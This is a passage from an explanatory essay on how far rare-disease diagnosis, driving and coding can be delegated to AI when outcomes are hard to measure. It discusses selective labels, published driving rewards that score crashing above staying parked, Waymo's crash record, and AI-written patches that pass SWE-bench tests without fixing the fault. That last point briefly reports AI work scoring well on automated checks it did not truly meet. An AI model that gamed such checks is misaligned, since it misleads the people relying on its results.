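The change of outcome could explain some of the fall, since people have heart problems for other reasons. But models trained only on forms of the disease visible on an ECG scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on the untested patients, with the same substitute outcome. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.310. This suggests that the choice of label caused much of the fall. A system for rare diseases could fail in the same way if doctors order genetic tests because of information missing from its data, such as a remark about a cousin.

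Statistical methods can correct for some of this selection, but they can't reveal what happened to a particular patient. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore uses experts' estimates of unobserved outcomes in neurological patients, and evaluates those cases separately from the ones whose outcomes are certain. The estimates allow systems to be tested on these cases, though experts and systems may make the same mistakes.

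### What the best systems can do

The newest systems combine a large language model with medical databases. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called DeepRare, which uses more than 40 tools. DeepRare turns a description of the patient into standard symptom terms, searches for papers and similar cases, and lists possible diseases. It then looks for more evidence about each disease and starts again if none fits.

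If a patient has had genetic sequencing, DeepRare can also use Exomiser, an older program that ranks genetic variants. The ranking is based on how rare and how harmful each variant is likely to be, and on how well the patient's symptoms match diseases linked to the variant's gene. This narrows thousands of variants to a short list.

Another system, liteOdyssey, follows written instructions for diagnosis. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues developed the instructions by running a language model on 50 solved cases (*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, 2026). For each case the model got wrong, a second model looked for the faulty step and proposed a correction, and clinicians decided which corrections to accept. The table shows how often each system ranked the correct disease first.

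| System | Test cases | Source of the correct answer | Correct disease ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | Pooled results on public benchmarks | Published diagnoses | 35.4% |
| DeepRare, symptoms only | Average over several collections | Published or hospital diagnoses | 57.2% |
| DeepRare, with genetic data | 168 patients at a Shanghai hospital | Genetic testing | 69.1% |
| Exomiser, with genetic data | The same 168 patients | Genetic testing | 55.9% |
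| liteOdyssey | 1,243 published cases | Published diagnoses | 59.3% |
| liteOdyssey | 515 patients with very difficult cases | Later diagnosis by a specialist network | 20.4% |

The 515 patients came from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whom ordinary medical investigation has failed to diagnose. Without liteOdyssey's instructions and tools, the same language model scored 16.7% on these patients, so liteOdyssey added 3.7 percentage points, compared with 32.8 on the published cases. These tests used GPT-5.3, so a newer model might do better. Even this group leaves out the hardest cases, because the network eventually diagnosed all 515.

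Other results also depend heavily on the patients and the information the system receives. DeepRare's score fell to 29% on records from a Boston hospital. *MIMIC-RD* found that leading language models did poorly on 145 real patients, and *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) calls the early results for language models mixed and often contradictory. Chen and colleagues compared DeepRare with their own system, RaDaR, at three Chinese hospitals. RaDaR included the correct disease in its top five 67% to 84% of the time, and DeepRare scored 21 to 35 percentage points lower. Much of that gap seems to come from DeepRare's reliance on standard symptom terms, since RaDaR's scores fell to 29% to 56% when it received only those terms instead of the full notes.

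According to Nguyen and colleagues, the correct diagnosis is generally unavailable while a doctor or system is working on a case, but experts can judge the reasoning, and sound reasoning leads to the right diagnosis. Their results give this some support, because the improvement was almost as large for 679 diseases that were not used to develop the instructions. But reasoning can look sound and still lead to the wrong disease. Doctors who reviewed DeepRare's references judged 95.4% of them reliable and relevant to its conclusion, even though its first choice is wrong in more than 40% of cases. Specialists who examined 200 of its failures found that in 41% the reasoning was coherent but gave some symptoms too much or too little weight.

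Every patient in these comparisons also has a known disease. A system that suggests five rare diseases for everyone isn't penalised for false alarms, because the comparisons include no healthy people. They also can't test whether a system recognises when no known disease fits.

### Trials with doctors

Chen and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed five prepared cases, using either internet search alone or internet search with RaDaR. Of the 84 doctors enrolled from 28 hospitals, 76 finished. RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.44 percentage points, which is a large gain, but somebody had already decided what information each case should contain. In a randomised trial in rheumatology, another language model saved doctors time but didn't make them more accurate, MedPage Today reported in *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

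To test whether RaDaR could have helped real patients sooner, Chen and colleagues gave it the records of their 113 patients one visit at a time. In 61% of cases, it listed the right disease before the doctors first wrote down that they suspected it. The average lead was 1.87 months, out of 46 months since the first symptoms, because most of the delay came before the patients reached these hospitals. RaDaR could list up to ten diseases at every visit, and the study didn't measure how much time and testing doctors would have spent on the wrong ones, or how often RaDaR would have flagged patients with ordinary illnesses.

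There is still little prospective evidence. Yu (2025) tested language models on rare blood diseases retrospectively and prospectively, and warned that biased answers may mislead doctors. A randomised study of a rare-disease system, planned for 150 participants, had not started recruiting by mid-2026, according to Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations. Veeva's *artificial intelligence for rare disease diagnosis*, which appears to describe the same study, says the doctors will work from a library of cases. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) welcomes DeepRare's approach but says its clinical impact is still unproven.

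### Naming a disease and deciding what to do

Somebody has to decide whom to test before there is any evidence to reason about. Zhao and colleagues designed DeepRare mainly for patients who already know they probably have a rare disease, and they leave screening other patients to future work. Suppose a follow-up test costs $500. Testing all 10,098 people flagged in the earlier example would cost about $5 million, or $51,000 for each patient found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease as well as the accuracy of the diagnosis. It may be a bargain if the disease is fatal and treatable, but a poor use of money if it is mild or has no treatment.

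Somebody must also decide when to stop testing. In a solved case, the search ends when the system finds the answer in the file, but a real patient's search may never reach an answer. Every extra test costs money, takes time and may cause harm. Stopping too early is also dangerous, because a plausible but wrong diagnosis discourages further investigation. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) presents a system that learned diagnosis through reinforcement learning, and says that later versions will need stricter checks before they may close a case. To decide when to stop, a system would need to know how often further tests succeed. Hospitals know this only for the patients they kept testing, so the labels here are selective too.

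The patient may want something other than the name of a disease. In Scientific American's *Where AI in Medicine Falls Short*, a palliative care doctor describes a boy he calls Peter, whose condition kept getting worse without explanation. Doctors sequenced his genes and found two subtle abnormalities that matched no known disease. That would count as a failure on a benchmark, but the result allowed his parents to set aside their hope of a diagnosis and decide which treatments they wanted for him. They agreed to a breathing tube because it might keep him out of hospital, and later chose to end the treatment that was keeping him alive.

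The doctor concludes that AI should help with diagnosis but not take over such decisions. One story can't show that machines could never make them, but it does show why a machine trained to score well on correct diagnoses would not learn to. Even a correct diagnosis brings mixed results. In Faye and colleagues' survey, 59% of people said they understood the disease's progression better afterwards, but 53% said their social life had got worse.

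Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, are sceptical of the hope that delegating diagnosis will give doctors more time for conversations like these. They expect hospitals to use the time saved to treat more patients, because patients treated and procedures performed are easy to count, while care is hard to measure. This is another case of the multitask problem, with the hospital as the agent.

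### When machine diagnoses become the training data

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once a diagnostic system clearly outperforms doctors, American malpractice law will push hospitals to use it, and a doctor who overrules it will take a serious legal risk. They expect demand for human specialists to fall as a result. Machines could soon produce most of the diagnoses in medical databases, and later systems will learn from those databases. They call the result a "diagnostic monoculture". If a system consistently misdiagnoses some set of symptoms, and doctors act on its diagnoses, there may be no data left that point to the right one.

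The problem could grow if doctors accepted every diagnosis from the system that finds 48 of 100 patients and stopped looking for the disease themselves. The records would then list 48 patients with the disease and the other 52 under more common diseases. Suppose a new system trained on these records finds 90% of the recorded cases, or 43 patients, and none of the others. A third system trained in the same way would find 39. Each new system would have a measured sensitivity of 90%, while true sensitivity would fall from 48% to 39%.

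This is a bad case because it assumes that no correct diagnosis ever comes from outside. Machine-made data aren't always harmful. About two thirds of RaDaR's 153,836 training cases were synthetic, and Chen and colleagues found that adding more synthetic cases improved its performance. But they could keep those cases separate and test the finished system on real patients from several hospitals, whereas a hospital database may not show whether a doctor reached a diagnosis independently or accepted a machine's suggestion.

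Froomkin and colleagues want the law to require meaningful participation by doctors. That would protect the records only if the doctors kept thinking for themselves. A hospital could ask them, at least for some patients, to write down their own diagnosis before seeing the system's, and could record how each diagnosis was reached.

### Do doctors have the same problem?

Doctors also learn from the cases they happen to hear about, so it would be unfair to reject a system merely because its missed cases are unknown. In the earlier example, doctors confirm the disease in 30 of the 100 patients who have it, and the system finds 48. Its measured sensitivity of 90% is far above its true sensitivity of 48%, but it still finds more patients than the doctors do, and together they could find 51.

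Some direct evidence suggests that systems can match specialists. Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with five doctors, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases, on 163 cases from the Shanghai hospital. DeepRare put the correct disease first in 64.4% of cases and the doctors did so in 54.6%. However, the doctors saw only a list of standard symptom terms and couldn't examine or question the patient. The researchers had also begun with 200 cases and removed those that doctors thought contained too little information, whereas in practice a doctor would ask for more.

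Doctors also have the advantage of differing from one another, which these comparisons leave out. If each doctor had an independent 30% chance of recognising a disease, a patient who saw three of them would have a 66% chance of a diagnosis. If every hospital used the same system, a patient whose disease it missed once would probably get the same answer everywhere. Doctors' mistakes aren't fully independent, since doctors attend similar medical schools and read each other's notes, but a single widely used system could make second opinions much less useful.

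Genetic tests provide better evidence than a doctor's or a system's opinion. They confirmed the diagnoses of the 168 Shanghai patients, and most rare diseases are genetic. Scientists describe roughly 250 to 280 new rare diseases every year, so a stored genome that does not lead to a diagnosis today may lead to one later.

But the tests can confirm a disease only in people who take them. Faye and colleagues surveyed only people with a confirmed diagnosis, and 90% of those who had a genetic test despite their doctors' reluctance turned out to have a genetic disease. That figure doesn't show how often the doctors were wrong to hesitate, because the survey left out everyone who insisted on a test and learned nothing from it.

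A hospital could avoid this bias by offering sequencing to a random sample of patients in a group where genetic disease is fairly common, whether or not their doctors suspect it. If 1 in 10 children with unexplained developmental delay had a detectable genetic disease, sequencing 1,000 of them would reveal about 100 cases. The hospital could then count how many of these cases a diagnostic system had missed, including children whom no doctor would have tested. For diseases with no known genetic cause, the hospital would still have to rely on what doctors eventually find.

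## How far can driving be delegated?

Driving leaves much better records than the diagnosis of rare diseases. Sensors track a car's every movement, and a serious crash rarely goes unnoticed. But good driving includes behavior that is hard to score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of making room for other drivers. They argue that a designer can reasonably reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will struggle to reward it for helping traffic flow.

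Suppose a car slows down to let a driver out of a side street. She saves 20 seconds, while the car and each vehicle behind it lose two. With four vehicles behind, the total cost is 10 seconds and the gesture is worthwhile. With fourteen behind, it costs 30 seconds and isn't. The car's records contain its own two-second delay, but not how long she would otherwise have waited or how many people were stuck further back. A fixed reward for giving way would teach the car to stop for everybody, and a reward for its own speed would teach it to stop for nobody. (A weaker reward for speed would at least reduce the conflict.)

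### What a crash costs in a published reward

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, in which a car learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. It lists eight things a reward might need to cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car. Most published rewards cover only a few. The reward below comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

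| What the car does | Points |
|---|---|
| Gets closer to its destination | 1 per metre |
| Speeds up | 0.05 per km/h |
| Suffers collision damage | −0.00002 for total damage |
| Drives onto the sidewalk | −2 if the whole car is on it |
| Drives into the other lane | −2 if the whole car is in it |

On a one-kilometre trip, a car that arrives safely earns 1,003 points, one that wrecks itself halfway earns 501, and one that never leaves its parking space earns 0. The wrecked car misses the points for the second half of the trip, but the penalty for the damage itself is no more than the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. This scoring therefore favours setting out over staying parked, even if the car is certain to crash halfway.

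Knox and colleagues could make the same comparison for nine rewards, and seven scored the crash above staying parked. (One of the seven was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.) The other two still penalised crashes far too little. Under one of these, a car has 20 seconds to turn at an intersection. It earns 1 for getting across, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A safe crossing scores 0.8, waiting until time runs out scores −1, and a crash scores −10.1. Compared with waiting, crossing safely gains 1.8 and crashing loses 9.1, so under this reward the car should go whenever it expects more than about five safe crossings for each crash.

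That is roughly one crash every 110 metres. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a crash about every kilometre would be acceptable, which is 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers crash. To hold the car at the intersection to the same standard as those drivers, the designers would have had to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

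Designers had a reason to keep the penalty low. A car that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, so a heavy penalty teaches it to stay parked, and it never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. All eight research teams that described their methods had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This catches obvious faults, but a reward adjusted in one simulated town may work badly elsewhere.

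At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of results. A penalty for changing lanes makes a car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Even progress is harder to score than it seems. A taxi service that drops every passenger halfway makes as much progress on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but most people would prefer the second.

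These papers describe research prototypes from 2020 or earlier, so they are not evidence about the cars now carrying passengers.

### Learning from human drivers

Developers can avoid writing a complete reward by training a car to copy people. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who have long worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describe a neural network that takes in video from the car's cameras and data about its motion, and predicts the path the car should take next. Training raises the probability the network assigns to the paths human drivers took.

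Imitating human drivers can teach a network to serve goals that nobody has measured. People leave gaps for merging cars and slow down for wobbling cyclists, so a network that copies them well should do some of this too. It will also copy common bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs.

A more serious problem is that the training score averages over all situations, most of which are routine. On a wide, empty road, people drift a little to the left or right, and a network can improve its score by predicting that drift more precisely. Suppose a dangerous obstacle appears in one scene out of 100,000, and every human driver steers round it. Network A predicts steering round it with a probability of 50%, and network B with 99%. The usual score is the negative logarithm of the probability, where lower is better, so A scores 0.69 on that scene and B scores 0.01. Averaged over all 100,000 scenes,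 B's advantage is about 0.000007. If A is better by 0.001 on ordinary roads, that far outweighs B's advantage, and A gets the better overall score even though it might hit the obstacle half the time.

To prevent this, developers add separate requirements like those in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proposal, such as a limit on collisions in a set of hazardous scenes. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and colleagues, several of them at Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of city driving to train a system that combined imitation with simple rewards for safety. It had over 38% fewer failures in the most difficult test scenes than a system trained by imitation alone, but it still had to learn courtesy from the human examples. Companies publish little about how they train the cars they deploy, so outsiders can't tell how much of those cars' behaviour comes from imitation.

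### Why deaths are too rare to count

Designers can decide how much a death should count in a reward. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every effect of a drive in money and note that in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million. At roughly one death per 100 million miles, the average risk comes to about 12 cents a mile. But it is hard to find out whether a particular car's risk is 12 cents or 50 cents a mile, because almost every trip ends without a death in either case.

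If a car's true death rate is r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles with no deaths, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA 2026) estimates that the United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2025. Its estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, as reported by Potter in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that it was no more dangerous than the average driver, based on the 2025 rate, or about 294 million based on the 2026 rate.

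Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles, which would have taken 100 test cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. They concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before people began to use them.

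Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has almost reached that distance, mostly by carrying passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its earlier figures total 220.6 million miles through March, so the fleet drove about 51 million miles in three months. At that pace, it would have passed 294 million in August.

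Even so, the 3/n rule doesn't apply to Waymo, because it requires that nobody has died. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74 and the distance needed to about 465 million miles. Excluding this crash because the Waymo did nothing wrong would be fair only if the crashes of blameless human drivers were excluded too.

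But this comparison also makes Waymo look worse than it is, because the national rate counts deaths across the miles of all vehicles, while the Waymo count includes every fatal crash that involves a Waymo. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person, there has been one death in 200 miles of driving, but each car has been in a fatal crash in only 100 miles. The national figure also includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's published comparisons cover only city streets.

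A safe car can easily fail such a test too. A car twice as safe as the average would have only a 22% chance of covering 294 million miles without a death. Measuring a car's death rate to within about 20% would take nearly 100 deaths. Even a car no safer than the average would have to drive over 9 billion miles for that many to occur, which would take about 46 years at Waymo's recent pace.

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. Its researchers have instead simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's system in place of one driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but crashes between human drivers can't include any new kind of crash that a machine might cause.

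### The record of driverless cars

Injuries happen often enough to be counted. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers every crash in which its vehicle hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the vehicle was legally parked. The figures for human drivers come from police records for the areas where Waymo operates.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
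|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row represents 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Such a small number could partly reflect luck, but the true reduction is very probably at least 85%. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries partly because, if serious injuries were counted alone, a car that turned them into deaths would appear safer.

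Waymo's own researchers produced these figures, but the methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the data and check the crashes against reports that NHTSA requires. The human benchmark involves more judgement, because Waymo assumes, based on a national estimate, that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

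The human crash rate also depends on where people drive. After Waymo adjusts for the streets its cars use, the rate ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The adjustment doesn't account for the time of day, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo would do against sober, attentive ones. Nobody has reliable figures for how far sober, attentive people drive. Human drivers also use older cars on average, but this seems to explain little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than human drivers overall.

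Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has long studied the safety of driverless cars, has argued that a good record on injuries doesn't show whether the cars also cause fewer deaths. He is right that the two could differ, but a car with 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would kill more people than they do only if its crashes followed an unusual pattern. These figures are therefore the best available evidence that driverless cars don't kill more people.

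A rate per mile also doesn't measure how many miles people travel. Waymo argues that its service could increase crashes overall only if it raised total driving by more than 80%, but the threshold depends on what the new trips replace. If Waymo's injury rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers, each mile of human driving it replaces offsets about four and a half extra Waymo miles. A Waymo trip taken instead of a train replaces no human driving, so it adds some risk of a crash.

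Waymo has reduced some kinds of crash much more than others. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, nearly half of all its injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so the totals don't show how often another driver hit a Waymo from behind. A car that brakes unexpectedly may be hard to share a road with even if it breaks no law. The totals include the collisions this braking causes, but not the near misses.

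### Failures that crash rates miss

In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving round a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, Texas, school bus cameras recorded Waymos illegally passing stopped buses at least 19 times that autumn, including after the company had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo issued a recall in December, which consisted of another software update, but the school district reported further violations afterwards. None of the Austin cases had injured a child, so they did not raise the crash rate. The violations were discovered because the buses already carried cameras to catch human drivers doing the same.

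Crash statistics also don't show how carefully a car was being driven before a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica, California. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev, the car was travelling at about 17 miles per hour when it braked, and Waymo said it had slowed to about 6 when it struck the child, who reported only minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board began an investigation. The car's quick braking probably made the crash less serious, but counting it as one injury crash doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school.

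Emergency crews had trouble with driverless cars much earlier. By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had recorded more than 50 cases that year in which the cars got in its way, for example by stopping in front of fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. Firefighters documented these problems in written reports, because a delayed fire engine doesn't count as a crash, even if somebody dies in the fire. The companies changed their software and trained crews to deal with the cars. California also passed a law, in force since July 2026, that lets emergency services send an electronic message requiring a company to direct its cars away from an area within two minutes.

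In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Such a request normally delays a few people briefly, but during the power cut so many cars asked at once that the answers came slowly, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. The company suspended its service and said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. A test of one car at one dark traffic light would probably not have revealed the problem.

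A maneuver meant to help other road users can cause harm in the wrong situation. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after some collisions, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay where they were after such a crash. It also failed to tell regulators about the dragging in its first written reports, and later paid penalties for this. Regulators who rely on a company's reports to find failures can't assess what the company leaves out.

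### Driving without a complete score

Companies put driverless cars on the road before anyone could measure their death rate or courtesy. They could do this partly because they delegated only part of the job of driving. Waymo began in a few cities with mild weather, and its cars can request help from people in confusing situations. New software has no record on the road, so before releasing it Waymo relies on simulations, tests and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

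It also helped that the most important goal, preventing deaths, has good substitutes. A driver who runs red lights will cause many injuries for each death, so fewer injuries are a reason to expect fewer deaths. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. That is a strong argument about crashes, but it applies less to blocked fire engines, which a model of crashes doesn't include.

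The failures with buses, fire engines and dark traffic lights happened in situations where a crash score gives little guidance, as the theory of unscored goals predicts. They didn't make the cars useless, and developers could turn each failure into a new test or rule once somebody had noticed it. This is a large advantage over the diagnosis of rare diseases, where a patient may never learn that a disease was missed, because a firefighter can see the car in front of her. But finding problems this way puts much of the burden on members of the public who haven't agreed to take part, such as the children getting off the buses in Austin.

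Small delays are much harder to notice. If Waymo's cars had held up other people by an average of one second per mile, the total by June 2026 would be about 75,000 hours. People don't report one-second delays, so the kind of complaints that exposed the other failures would not reveal this one. The system may have learned enough courtesy from human drivers to avoid such delays, but its crash record can't show whether it did.

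## Which other kinds of work are affected?

Anyone can see when a driverless car is blocking a fire engine, but in much other work people can't judge a result by looking at it. Some AI researchers think how fast AI improves at a kind of work depends largely on whether a person or a program can check the results, and they expect slower progress where neither can.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei claims that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He calls this "verifier's law" and starts from the observation that finding an answer and checking it can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds,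 but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train AI on: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. One task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. A program can test whether the 11 fit, and solutions can be ranked by the size of the outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve worked on this problem by proposing solutions, scoring them and building on the best. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

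Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, makes a similar argument about practice in *Verifiability*. In the 1980s, programmers could automate work they could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping. Now they can also automate work they can verify, because a system can practise it. Karpathy says the task must be resettable, so that the system can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt. A simulated car can practise the same junction a million times, but a doctor can't return a patient to their original condition and try again. Wei's conditions don't mention the need to reset. Where practice is impossible, Karpathy says, developers must rely on imitation or hope that training on other tasks carries over.

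Wei's main evidence is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to verify. But he also says that a benchmark without quick, reliable checks would struggle to become popular. Existing benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to verify, so they can't show that AI improves more slowly at those tasks. Nobody has a unit for measuring verifiability either, so the law is a rough prediction about which tasks AI will master first.

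### The price of a check

A check may be possible but too expensive. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this problem. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.) For each task i, they compare the cost of having AI do it with the cost of having a person verify the result:

Cost to automate = Hᵢ / (K × (A + P))

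Cost to verify = w × tᵢ / S

Hᵢ is how much information the task requires, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a firm's private knowledge. In the cost to verify, w is an expert's wage, tᵢ is how long the truth about the result takes to emerge, and S is the expert's experience. A firm automates the task if doing so costs less than human labour. It checks the result if doing so costs less than B, the most it is willing to spend on verification.

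Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 2, and the firm will spend up to $80 on a check. If the truth takes one hour to emerge, the check costs $50 and the firm pays for it. If it takes ten hours, the check costs $500 and the firm skips it. Checks can cost even more with a more experienced expert. If someone with four times the experience earns eight times the wage, each check costs twice as much.

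The two thresholds divide all work into four zones.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Finding a mathematical proof |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Writing a huge program that would need a line-by-line audit |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Mending a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Helping parents decide on treatment for a dying child |

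Catalini and colleagues give the proof and the program as examples, and the pipe and the parents fit their definitions. They worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm saves money by using AI but nobody can afford to check whether the work is sound.

To track this danger, Catalini and colleagues subtract the share of tasks that people can affordably verify from the share that AI can cheaply do. They call the result the measurability gap. It can be misleading, because it doesn't show whether the same tasks are in both shares. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 60 are cheap to automate and 60 are affordable to verify, but only 35 are both. The gap is zero, yet 25 tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify, which puts them in the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues recognise that these 25 tasks are what matters, but they track the gap because they expect it to grow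 as the zone does.

Much of the model is assumption. Its simplified version assumes that the cost of automating any task falls towards zero as computing power grows, which already implies that AI will eventually do nearly everything. The model also assumes that unverified AI work adds nothing to useful output, although a program that nobody reviewed may still work.

Another strong assumption is that the cost of verification rises in proportion to the wait. A ten-year loan would then cost ten times as much to check as a one-year loan, even if the banker spent an hour on each. Catalini and colleagues argue that somebody is responsible for the loan the whole time. That responsibility is a real cost, but a bank with thousands of loans can spread the risk and learn from the ones that fail early. The economist Susan Athey made the more modest point that when an algorithm grants ten-year loans,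 it is hard to learn quickly whether it works, and hard to improve it (Chipman 2018, *Susan Athey*).

Some evidence supports parts of the argument. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, mentions two figures that Catalini and colleagues use. The first is a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. The fall fits Catalini and colleagues' fear that beginners who no longer do routine work will never gain enough experience to check it, but it is not yet evidence that anyone has become less able to check. The second is a rise in AI systems' success on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. But SWE-bench measures success with automatic tests, which miss much of what programmers want.

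### Passing tests and writing usable code

Software should suit verifier's law well, because a computer can run a program and check the result. SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, gives an AI system the code of an open-source project and a description of a fault. The system writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the fault. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, one set of tests checks that the fault is gone, and another checks that everything else still works. The procedure doesn't score whether another programmer could read the patch.

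METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR adjusted the models' scores for this strictness. For example, a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time received an adjusted score of 50%.

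Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than on the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were verbose or ignored the project's standards, others broke unrelated code, and some, according to the maintainers, didn't fix the original fault. The tests therefore left out some qualities that mattered to maintainers, and also missed some failures to fix the fault, which they were meant to detect.

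METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do better. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after hearing the maintainer's objections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better. But Gabe Orlanski, who tests how well AI systems extend their own earlier code, found structural problems in code written by two models from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to copy and paste, GPT-5.3 Codex added needless layers of abstraction, and both wrote single functions that did far too much.

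The tests also reject good work. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) describes how, in February 2026, OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified as a measure of the best systems. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI had considered the benchmark's error rate relatively low, but in September 2026 it rated the benchmark as flawed.

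METR's maintainers checked 27 problems for wrongly rejected patches and found only 1 problem with such a patch. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI looked where such errors were most likely. Faulty tests can make a model look worse than it is on some problems and better on others, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

A maintainer's approval is a proxy too. Maintainers want code that will still be easy to change in five years, but they can't know whether they have it until then. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) mentions a 2014 study of 659,501 proposed changes, in which a contributor's earlier contact with the project and social ties to its maintainers improved the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a 2026 study of 1,210 accepted bug fixes, which found that acceptance was a poor indicator of the code's later quality.

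### More code, a few more products

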